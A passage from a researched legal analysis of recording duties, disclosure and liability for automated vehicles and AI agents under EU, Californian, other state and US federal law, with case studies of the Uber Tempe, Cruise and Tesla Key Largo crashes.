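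A company might also record the data and delete them before anyone sues. The directive sets no general penalty for this, and recital 43 leaves sanctions for breaching a disclosure order to national law. American courts, by contrast, can penalize parties for lost evidence. The Expert Group's proposed presumption for missing logs would have gone further than the directive does. The directive strengthens existing recording duties but is a poor substitute for them.

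### Which products and which countries

The directive applies to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. Cars that went on the market earlier stay under the 1985 directive, which has no equivalent of Articles 9 and 10. A software update could bring an older car under the new directive if it modifies the car substantially, because recitals 39 and 40 treat a substantially modified product as new. For several years, though, most crashes will involve cars under the old rules.

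Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Austria looks certain to be late. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the consultation on a draft law ended on 12 November and that the government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December. Germany appears to be ready, since *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the new law will cover apps, other software and AI systems from 9 December. We can't infer much about the other 25 member states from these two.

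Delay matters because a claimant generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Austrian courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but could not create a disclosure procedure that contradicts existing law.

### What the directive covers when an AI agent causes harm

A developer that supplies an AI agent commercially is a manufacturer under the directive, and so is a company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand. Whether an injured person can recover depends on the kind of damage:

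| What a defective agent does | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Switches off the heating, and a resident falls ill from cold | Yes, as personal injury |
| Deletes family photographs that have no backup | Yes, including the cost of restoring them |
| Deletes a company's customer database | No, because the data serve a professional purpose |
| Places a ruinous share order | No, because the loss is purely financial |
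| Publishes someone's medical records | Not by itself, though data protection law may help |

The rules cover a laptop that its owner uses for both work and private life but, oddly, not a file that she uses for both.

The exclusion of financial loss matters most for agents that shop, trade or manage accounts. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's terms, which make customers bear the losses that the bank's AI agent causes. The directive does not prevent such terms for lost money, but a seller cannot exclude liability for injuries by contract. The directive therefore gives developers a reason to log actions that could injure someone, but much less reason to log transactions, which are mostly what office agents carry out.

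### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that could have covered some of these losses. It would have applied to fault-based claims under national law, including claims by companies and claims for financial loss where that law allowed them.

Its disclosure rule covered high-risk AI systems. A person who suspected that such a system had harmed her could first ask the company for evidence. If the company refused, she could ask a court to order disclosure, even before suing for damages, provided her claim was plausible. The court could also order the company to preserve evidence. If the company disobeyed, the court would presume the breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove.

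A second presumption concerned causation. The claimant would have to establish that the defendant was at fault and that the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, caused the damage. If the fault had probably influenced that output or failure, the court could presume a causal link between the two. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption applied only where proving the link would be excessively difficult.

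The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Opponents had argued that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive already covered the problem, and that companies needed time to adapt to both before another law. Supporters replied that people with losses the directive does not cover would depend on 27 national systems, some with weak disclosure rules. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, opposed the withdrawal.

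The opponents' argument is strong for physical injuries but weak for lost money. Still, the proposal would have helped fewer victims of AI agents than its supporters suggested, because claimants would still have had to prove fault and many office agents would not count as high-risk. Its most useful provision for these victims would have let courts order that evidence be preserved before a claim, which the Product Liability Directive leaves to national law.

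Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that by October 2026 lawmakers were arguing over whether to bring back AI liability rules, and that the centrist parties allied with Commission President Ursula von der Leyen were divided. A Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The Product Liability Directive already covers exploding chargers, so the comparison works better as a defence of existing EU law. An agent that empties a bank account is a harder case for that law than a faulty charger.

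## United States: state permits, federal crash reports and civil courts

In the United States, the federal government regulates the vehicle, each state decides who may operate it on its roads, and courts decide who pays after a crash, mostly under state law. Unlike in Britain, no insurer has to pay first just because the ADS was driving. An injured person usually has to prove that someone was careless or that a product was defective, so she may need the vehicle's data from the start.

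The road safety regulator NHTSA sets federal safety standards, and manufacturers certify their own compliance, without the type approval before sale that Europe requires. Federal law bars states from enforcing a different standard for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance, but it also provides that meeting a federal standard does not by itself defeat a claim for damages. The federal standards do not require a recorder comparable to the UN's DSSAD, so any duty to record what an ADS did comes from the states.

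### California's 30 seconds

California adopted its recorder rule before it had driverless cars. Under *Section 38750* (2019) of the California Vehicle Code, a company seeking to use an autonomous vehicle beyond testing must certify that the vehicle has a separate device for storing sensor data. The device must keep data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, in a read-only format, until someone extracts it. The law requires the data to be preserved for three years after the collision but does not specify who must preserve it, whereas German law makes the vehicle's keeper responsible.

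The rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted on 28 April 2026 keep both figures. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* repeats them for commercial use, and its *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* also applies them to test vehicles.

On the dark motorway in the earlier example, California's 30-second recording would begin about 917 metres from the hazard and include the 22 seconds before the hazard appeared. The UN's seven-second images would include none of those 22 seconds.

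In other respects the Californian duty is narrower than the UN's:

- It covers sensor data, and does not mention the objects that the software detected or the commands it gave. An expert might have the raw laser measurements of a pedestrian and still not know whether the software recognised her.
- It covers the time before the collision and nothing after it. In the 2023 crash that cost the robotaxi company Cruise its permits, the car dragged a pedestrian after the first impact.
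- It applies to collisions "while the vehicle is operating in autonomous mode".

That last condition could exclude some of the crashes in which the record matters most. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. According to the California State Assembly's hearing background paper, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), federal investigators found that a rounding error had shut down the ADS less than 2.5 seconds before the crash. Read literally, the recorder duty would not apply, because the car was no longer in autonomous mode when it crashed. A sensible court would probably resist that reading, but clearer drafting would have avoided the problem.

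The DMV also appears to have made the recording harder for outsiders to read. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a marked-up copy of the rules, includes a requirement that a "commercially available tool" be able to retrieve the data. The clean text omits this requirement and requires only "an external device capable of downloading and storing the data", which could be one that only the manufacturer owns.

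Keeping recordings for three years is long enough for most claims. Adults in California normally have two years to sue for an injury, so the recording should outlast the deadline by a year. Children have longer, so a recording could be deleted before their deadline, as it could under the 39 months proposed in Britain. The three-year period matches the deadline for adults less closely than the British proposal does.

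### What companies must report

Under the 2018 rules, companies had to send crash reports and yearly disengagement reports to the DMV for vehicles they were testing. A disengagement was a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or safety required the test driver to take over. Companies with a permit for commercial service did not have to file either report with the DMV, but they submitted crash data voluntarily and had to report crashes to NHTSA.

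| Report to the DMV | 2018 rules | 2026 rules, test vehicles | 2026 rules, commercial vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Test vehicles only | Yes, to federal deadlines | Yes, to federal deadlines |
| Disengagements | Yearly, test vehicles only | No | No |
| System failures after which a person took over | Not separately | Monthly, if there is a test driver | Quarterly, at Level 3 |
| Immobilisations | No | Monthly, if driverless | Quarterly, at Levels 4 and 5 |
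| Hard braking | No | Monthly | No |
| Miles driven | Yearly, test vehicles only | Monthly | Quarterly |

An immobilisation occurs when a driverless vehicle stops in a live traffic lane and cannot continue, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. The report records how many minutes the vehicle was stopped, how the company tried to move it, and whether it was blocking an emergency vehicle or standing on railway tracks. According to the California State Assembly paper, the DMV had previously learned of such incidents from social media and the news.

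The legal definition of "immobilised" excludes some serious disruption. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, cars run by Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers rang the company 31 times about moving them and once waited on hold for 53 minutes. Many of those stops might never appear in a report, because a car that blocks a junction for ten minutes and then drives on by itself does not legally count as immobilised.

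Hard braking has a numerical threshold. A company must report a braking event if all of the following apply:

- the ADS was driving on a public road with a speed limit of at least 35 mph;
- the vehicle slowed by at least 3 metres per second (about 11 km/h);
- its deceleration exceeded 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second.

Braking at 6 metres per second squared for half a second is just enough to require a report. The company must report what kind of object the system perceived, how far away it was and how fast the gap was closing. One permitted answer is "no recognized object", which would reveal a car that brakes for no reason. Such braking endangers the driver behind. The California State Assembly paper cites research finding that 58 per cent of the autonomous vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions.

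This resembles the near-miss record that the UN experts postponed, and it partly answers their question of what counts as a near miss by measuring only the vehicle's own motion. It has two large gaps. The speed threshold excludes California's many 25 mph streets, where children are most likely to run into the road. The monthly duty also ends once a vehicle enters commercial service, when its mileage is likely to grow.

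### Why the DMV dropped disengagement reports

In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV says that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The reports included precautionary and routine switches to manual driving, so a company with cautious test drivers could look worse than one that allowed riskier driving. Commenters had asked the DMV to replace the reports with a measure of system failures.

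The new measure counts cases in which a test driver took over because a malfunction kept the ADS from driving reliably. Companies must report every such case, even if a simulation suggests that nothing bad would have happened. Each report gives the time, place and cause in language that "a non-technical person can understand".

The reason for the change is sound, but the new rule gives companies more room to decide what counts. Suppose a test driver brakes because she thinks the car is about to pull out in front of a cyclist. If every component was working but the software had misjudged the cyclist's speed, the company might conclude that there was no malfunction and report nothing. The definition includes "degraded" performance, so the DMV could disagree, but it would first have to learn of the episode.

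### Notices that carry no fine

A police officer who sees a driverless car run a red light has no driver to ticket, so a 2024 California statute created the notice of noncompliance, which the officer issues to the manufacturer. The California State Assembly paper gives 1 January 2026 as the start date for these notices, but under the DMV's rules officers may issue them from 1 July 2026.

The notice records the alleged offence, the date, time and place, the number plate, and confirmation that the ADS was engaged. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it as a priority because the driving was dangerous.

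The DMV may then demand technical information, including:

- the status of the sensors, and audio and video from the start of the traffic stop until the officer has finished;
- the vehicle's speed and acceleration, and its distance from relevant objects;
- the acceleration, braking and steering commands that the ADS issued;
- camera footage marked with the objects that the system was tracking.

Together these cover perception, commands and physical outcome, which is more than the compulsory recorder has to store. The recorder saves only data from before a collision, so if a car runs a red light and hits nothing, no recording rule requires the company to have kept data from the seconds when it approached the junction. The audio and video on the DMV's list begin with the stop, after the alleged offence. The list is not exhaustive, so the DMV can ask for earlier footage, but that footage may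 no longer exist.

Critics have focused on the lack of a penalty. The California State Assembly paper points out that a human driver pays a fine and can eventually lose her licence, whereas a notice has no specified consequence and it is unclear what the DMV will do with one. The paper also warns that police need not send the DMV a copy. This is true of traffic stops, where the officer leaves the notice in the car and the DMV relies on the company to forward it. But if an officer sees an offence and doesn't stop the car, the rules require the officer to send a copy within 72 hours.

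A notice does little to help an injured person either. Under *§ 38752* of the California Vehicle Code, it creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the manufacturer can contest it. It may help her mainly as a police officer's dated statement that the ADS was driving.

Still, the lack of a fine matters less because the DMV controls the company's permit. Before 2026 it could only suspend or revoke a permit, which made it reluctant to act. Now it can also limit a fleet's size, area or hours, or require a person on board. Losing half its cars for a month would hurt a robotaxi company far more than a traffic fine. But unlike a fine, which follows from the offence, these limits depend on officials choosing to act.

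The DMV can also request information about an incident. The company must then provide the software version and a full description of the incident, including "all contributing factors that led to or caused" it. Like the British power to question a company's staff, this duty requires people to explain what the machine did. The DMV can suspend a company's permit for failing to respond or for giving the DMV incorrect or misleading information, and can suspend it immediately if the company misrepresents the safety of its ADS.

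### Texas, Arizona and Nevada

Other states with large amounts of testing require much less. The California State Assembly paper counts 1,352 federally reported ADS crashes in California since 2021, 435 in Arizona, 237 in Texas and fewer than 100 in every other state. These totals reflect where the companies drive, so they don't show which state is safer.

| State | Whom traffic law treats as the operator | What the vehicle must record |
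|---|---|---|
| California | The person in the driver's seat or, if it is empty, whoever causes the ADS to engage | Sensor data from 30 seconds before a collision, kept for three years |
| Nevada | Whoever causes the ADS to engage, even from outside the vehicle | The same, in nearly the same words |
| Texas | The owner of the ADS | Basic vehicle data, such as speed or location |
| Arizona | The ADS itself | Nothing specific to automated driving |

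California's definition seems to allow for a robotaxi passenger "engaging" the technology by ordering a ride. Under the 2026 rules, however, a passenger may summon the vehicle or enter a destination but does not engage the technology, which leaves the company as the party that does.

In Texas, section 545.453 of the Transportation Code, enacted in 2017, treats the owner of the ADS as the operator only when judging compliance with traffic laws. The vehicle must carry a "recording device", but the definition includes any manufacturer-installed device that records data such as speed and direction. An ordinary event data recorder would probably satisfy it, so a Texas court could learn the car's speed but little about what the software detected. A 2025 law added a state authorisation for commercial driverless services.

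Arizona's 2021 statute treats the engaged system as the driver. Because the system cannot pay a fine, police can cite the company that certified the vehicle to the state. The statute requires that certification and a plan for dealing with the police, but it does not require a recorder. Nevada's rule, in chapter 482A of its administrative code, is similar enough to California's to suggest that one state copied the other.

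None of these definitions settles who pays damages. California's applies only to its autonomous vehicle statute, and Texas expressly limits its own. The definitions can still affect a claim indirectly, because American courts often treat a breach of traffic law as evidence of carelessness.

How much each legislature wanted to supervise or attract the industry explains the differences between the four states' recording rules better than liability law does. Two of the states require 30 seconds of sensor data, one accepts a basic recorder and one requires nothing. Yet a person injured in any of them would mostly rely on the same two kinds of claim, carelessness and product defect, and would need much the same evidence.

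### The federal crash-reporting order

NHTSA collects crash reports nationwide under its Standing General Order, which it first issued in 2021 and amended for the third time in June 2025. The Order covers both ADS vehicles and Level 2 driver assistance. A crash is reportable if the system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before it, even if the system shut down at the last moment, as Pony.ai's did. California's recorder rule would be better with the same wording.

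As amended in 2025, the Order gives companies five days to report more serious crashes, including those in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or the vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies report less serious ADS crashes monthly if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Before the amendment, the deadlines were stricter and companies had to report minor crashes whatever the damage.

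A federal agency needs approval from the White House budget office to collect information like this, and the approval expires. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA asked in May for a three-year reinstatement, with changes that reduce the reporting burden and focus on "safety critical information". These are probably the changes made in the 2025 amendment. NHTSA had received 14 comments on an earlier notice and invited more by 25 June.

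If NHTSA rescinds the Order, California will still require companies to send the DMV the same reports under the June 2025 terms. But for commercial vehicles, the state rule also accepts "the equivalent" if NHTSA revises its requirements, so looser federal requirements could weaken California's reports too.

The law firm Covington notes that the two sets of duties overlap and suggests that federal law might override some of California's equipment requirements, such as the light that shows when the ADS is engaged. The same argument could apply to the recorder, although the statute makes it "separate from" any other device that the law requires, so it need not interfere with the federal rule on event data recorders. Covington also reports that the Teamsters union has promised legal action against the new rules and that state and federal politicians have promised to overturn them.

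As introduced in the House, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require a safety case for automated vehicles nationwide and limit states' power to regulate how an ADS performs. The House passed an earlier bill of the same name in 2017, but it died in the Senate. That bill would have overridden state performance rules and preserved claims for damages. A similar law could remove California's recorder requirement, leaving injured Californians able to sue but without the recorder's data. That would be a bad result unless Congress also required a recorder under federal law.

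### The event data recorder and its owner

Part 563 of the federal vehicle safety regulations does not require cars to have event data recorders, but nearly all manufacturers fit them. If a car has one, the rule specifies what it must store and requires the manufacturer to make a tool for reading it commercially available. California's clean text does not provide for this kind of access.

The original rule required five seconds of pre-crash data at two readings a second. In December 2024 NHTSA extended this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second. Under the original timetable, the change was to apply to most new vehicles from September 2027. The longer recording will let courts see the approach to a crash as well as the emergency itself, but still not whether an ADS was driving, because the rule does not require vehicles to record that.

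Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in an event data recorder belong to the vehicle's owner or lessee. Anyone else needs that person's consent or a court's authorisation to retrieve them, with exceptions for federal investigations, emergency medical help and anonymous safety research. This protects private motorists from having their car's data used against them without a court's involvement. A robotaxi company gets the same protection because it owns the vehicle.

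The Act covers only event data recorders as the federal rule defines them. It does not clearly cover California's sensor recordings or the other data that a modern car produces. The Daily Journal's *Vehicle technology and accident investigation* tells injury lawyers that useful evidence may now be in cameras, radar, satellite navigation and the maker's remote data services, and that finding out what exists is a separate task.

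California's privacy rules affect what manufacturers report more than what vehicles record. A manufacturer of privately owned vehicles must report immobilisations and system failures but may leave out the time, the place and the vehicle's identity. The DMV can still count failures across a fleet, which is what a supervisor needs, but a driver could not find her own incident in the reports.

### What an injured person can get without suing

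Suppose a robotaxi hits a cyclist in San Francisco. She was not in a car, so she has no recorder of her own.

| Material | Can she get it without suing? |
|---|---|
| Report to NHTSA | Yes, in the version that NHTSA publishes |
| Reports and answers to the California DMV | Possibly, in redacted form, through a public records request |
| The robotaxi's event data recorder | Only if the company consents |
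| The 30 seconds of sensor data | Only if the company consents |

The published reports could confirm that an ADS was engaged and give the company's version of events. They may omit what the cyclist most needs, because companies can ask NHTSA to keep parts confidential, and some have had the entire narrative removed. In California, a company must also give the DMV a redacted copy of whatever it submits and justify the redactions. That copy "may be subject to disclosure". If the DMV has demanded the braking commands, she might learn that they exist but be unable to read them.

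German law would give her a right to ask the keeper for data before suing. California's recorder rule gives her no such right, and only the DMV has an express power to demand the data. But once she sues, she can demand relevant data and testimony from the company, so an American legislature has less need to create a special right of access. The three-year preservation period is useful mainly to someone in her position, since a regulator that receives crash reports within days or weeks could ask for the data long before the period ends. The recorder therefore serves liability as well as oversight, whereas the monthly and quarterly reports are almost purely for oversight.

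She has to decide whether to sue before she has seen the evidence. A lawyer can immediately write to the company and demand that it preserve everything, which makes later deletion risky. A California court can also order steps to preserve evidence before a lawsuit, but not to help her find out whether she has a claim. Texas has a weaker recorder rule, but Rule 202 of its Rules of Civil Procedure lets a court authorise questioning under oath to investigate a possible claim. A cyclist in Texas might therefore be able to question an engineer before suing, even about data that Texas law didn't require the company to keep.

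## Three crashes in which the record was decisive or withheld

A court's power to demand evidence helps a claimant only if the company recorded the right facts and hands them over. After a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, Uber gave federal investigators a detailed log that exposed faults in its software. After a crash in San Francisco in 2023, Cruise had video of its robotaxi dragging a woman along the road, but did not tell regulators about the dragging when it first briefed them. In a lawsuit over a 2019 crash in Florida, Tesla said it did not have data that turned out to be on its servers.

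### Uber, Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with an ADS that Uber was still developing. Its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat and had the job of watching the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, reconstructed the last seconds from data that Uber supplied. This timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

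| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detected her; speed 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary | Held its speed |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Held its speed |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Held its speed |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and other | Switched between next lane and stationary | Held its speed |
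| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Held its speed |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Held its speed |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her; slowing slightly for a planned turn |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Registered an emergency and suppressed braking; speed 43 mph |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
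| 0.02 | No new entry | No new entry | Vasquez took the wheel; speed 39 mph |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and predicted her path from the new label alone. It generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only by tracking that person continuously as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Although she was walking across the road, the software did not place her in the car's path until the last 1.5 seconds before impact.

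The software then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay for emergencies that needed unusually hard or sudden braking, because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to step in, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

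The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the delay mattered. Braking at Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and within that limit the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. The failure to predict her path was therefore the more serious fault. Uber later ran revised software on the crash data and reported that it would have started braking more than four seconds before impact and prevented the crash.

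Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's ADS was running. In Volvo's simulations, the braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and hit the pedestrian at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed the sensors worked ideally, so the result on the road might have been somewhat worse.

The Tempe crash shows why a recorder should store what the car perceives as well as how it moves. Speed and braking data alone would have shown a car that hardly slowed, which could also happen if a pedestrian stepped out from behind a van. Video alone would have been misleading, because Herzberg appears in it only about two seconds before impact. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said any driver would have had difficulty avoiding her. The log shows that the car had detected her 3.6 seconds before she became visible on the video.

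### What Uber's log left open

The ADS log could not show what an attentive person would have seen, so police returned at night to find out. One officer, who was about Herzberg's height, wore dark clothes and held a bicycle. Another, driving the crashed car slowly, could see the first officer from 637 feet (194 metres). The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact.

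Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. A camera facing the driver's seat showed her looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, including five of the last six seconds. Her phone was outside the camera's view, but police obtained records from streaming services showing that her account had been playing a television programme throughout the trip.

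The log is incomplete even about the car's own actions. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* says that a slight communication delay left it unclear whether the gradual slowdown had begun before Vasquez took the wheel. A recorder should therefore store both the time when the software issues a command and the time when the vehicle carries it out.

Investigators also could not use the log to explain Uber's management decisions. They needed interviews and company documents to learn that Uber had cut its crews from two operators to one about five months before the crash, and that its supervisors rarely reviewed the driver-facing video.

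The investigators compared Uber's motion data with recordings from Volvo's control modules, and the two matched. They had no second source for the classifications, because only Uber's system had made them. The lack of a second source probably did little harm in Tempe, where the data Uber supplied counted heavily against it. It would have been a more serious weakness if the data had cleared Uber.

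### Who was prosecuted

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, explains that the felony could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

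Prosecutors brought no charges against Uber or its officials, according to Streetsblog USA's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019), and the company quickly settled with Herzberg's family. The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety practices, Herzberg's decision to cross there, and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing causes.

The log would have supported a strong civil claim against Uber, but Uber and the family settled, so no court tested it. The family could not have relied on the NTSB's findings, because federal law bars any part of an NTSB accident report from evidence in a damages claim about the accident. They would have needed the underlying data and their own expert to interpret it.

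### Cruise, San Francisco, 2023

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked hard but still hit her. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it.

Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors (GM), hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what Cruise had told the authorities. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services. The lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Smith (2024) points out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about those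 of GM, which was also the firm's client. The report is therefore good evidence of what Cruise's employees wrote at the time, but weaker evidence of what they intended.

Within minutes of the crash, Cruise had a 14-second video, which ended before the car dragged the woman. A 45-second video from nine cameras, which included the dragging, was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not notify anyone until it had uploaded the rest of the car's data at 6:28 a.m. An engineer had already worked out from other data that the car had moved with the woman underneath, and had told colleagues at 3:45 a.m. More than 100 employees knew this before Cruise's first meeting with officials.

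Their plan for the meetings was to play the 45-second video and let it "speak for itself".

| Contact on 3 October | What officials saw | Did Cruise mention the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office, 9:05 a.m. | The full video, with connection problems | No |
| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | An interrupted video that did not reach the dragging | No |
| California DMV, 11:30 a.m. | Disputed | No |
| CPUC, telephone call at about 12:30 p.m. | Nothing; the two sides dispute whether Cruise offered the video | No |
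| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments, 3:30 p.m. | The full video, clearly and several times | Yes, when officials asked |

The last meeting shows that the video could reveal the dragging when it played properly. But it is a poor method of disclosure if it depends on a good internet connection and on shocked officials noticing the right camera angle. Cruise's staff understood how much the dragging mattered. Notes from their preparation for the NHTSA meeting record a company lawyer's view that it was the "biggest issue candidly".

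Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon. Its written report, filed about an hour later, left out the dragging, although NHTSA's Standing General Order requires "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". In its ten-day report, Cruise stated no updates. It disclosed the dragging in its 30-day report, filed on 3 November, after GM urged it to.

Cruise had recorded the crash from nine angles but had no reliable record of what it showed the DMV. The DMV believed it had seen a shorter video, while most of the Cruise employees present remembered playing the full one. A forensic examination of the presenter's computer could not establish which version was played.

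The DMV then demanded the nine-camera footage. On 13 October Cruise played a six-camera version, which lacked the angles that most clearly showed the impact and the pullover. Cruise uploaded the 45-second video the same day, after the DMV insisted. The CPUC received the video on 19 October with a written answer that described the pullover but not the dragging.

Even the 45-second video did not record everything. Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation could not establish exactly what Cruise's remote assistance team saw that evening. One remote worker told a colleague that the car "was already pulling over to the side", but two members of the team never spoke to Quinn Emanuel. Similarly, the company's database showed which employees had opened the crash file, but not whether they had looked at the photographs of the scene.

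### What it cost Cruise

| Body or person | Consequence |
|---|---|
| California DMV | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 |
| CPUC | $112,500 penalty in June 2024, after Cruise had offered $75,000 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million civil penalty in September 2024 for incomplete crash reports |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000 criminal fine in November 2024, under an agreement that deferred prosecution |
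| The injured woman | A settlement that press reports put at $8 million to $12 million |

Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired, found that the evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise had intended to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and bad judgement. Ten months later, Cruise admitted in its agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. That admission deserves more weight than a finding by a firm the company had hired. Even Quinn Emanuel's report includes messages in which employees repeated a colleague's remark that Cruise was "lucky" the DMV had missed the dragging.

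The three official penalties come to about $2.1 million, far less than the reported settlement. Losing its permits hurt Cruise much more. It also recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a collision, and 11 employees involved in the briefings left the company. According to the California State Assembly, Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in late 2024.

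Cruise's failure calls for a duty of full disclosure, because recording more would not have prevented it. The company would have to deliver the complete file and state in writing every important fact it knows about the crash. Delivering the file would also leave a record of what the regulator received and when. California's 2026 rules on information requests and Britain's new offences on withheld safety information partly establish such a duty.

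### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the SUV. Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Angulo was badly injured.

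Autopilot was Level 2 driver assistance, so McGee remained responsible for driving. The plaintiffs argued that a defective system and the way Tesla had promoted it had contributed to his mistake. They did not need to prove that the car was driving itself.

The data dispute concerned a "collision snapshot", a file of video and vehicle data that the car created at the time of the crash. According to news coverage of the trial, the car sent the file to Tesla within minutes and then deleted its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the data.

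The plaintiffs hired forensic experts, including a hacker who specialised in Tesla's software, to examine a chip from the car. Deleting a file usually removes only the entry recording its location, so the contents can survive until something overwrites them. *The Washington Post* reported in August 2025 that the hacker found the missing data on the chip, and that Tesla later acknowledged in court that the data had been on its servers all along. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing evidence. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake, and one of its lawyers called its handling of the data clumsy but not improper.

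The plaintiffs used the recovered data to argue that Autopilot had detected the hazard ahead but neither braked nor warned McGee in time. Tesla blamed McGee, who it said was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. It also said that no car in 2019 would have prevented the crash. Tesla's explanation also depends on the car's data, because a roadside witness could not have seen the pedal. A complete record could therefore have helped both sides, which makes an honest mistake more plausible but does not excuse it.

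### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and attributed the rest to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the sums Tesla must pay. The total losses below are calculated from Tesla's 33 per cent share.

| Award | Total loss | Tesla must pay |
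|---|---|---|
| Benavides's estate | About $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | Not applicable | $200 million |
| Total | About $129 million | $242.6 million |

More than four-fifths of what Tesla owes is punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate for a loss. Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

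It is unclear from the verdict how much the missing data influenced the jury. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* reports that trust in Tesla came up several times during the trial, including in closing arguments about the name "Autopilot". A dispute about hidden evidence is unlikely to have helped Tesla's credibility, but the jury could have reached the same result based on the design and marketing alone.

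Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash* reports that Tesla argues driver error, not a design defect, caused the crash.

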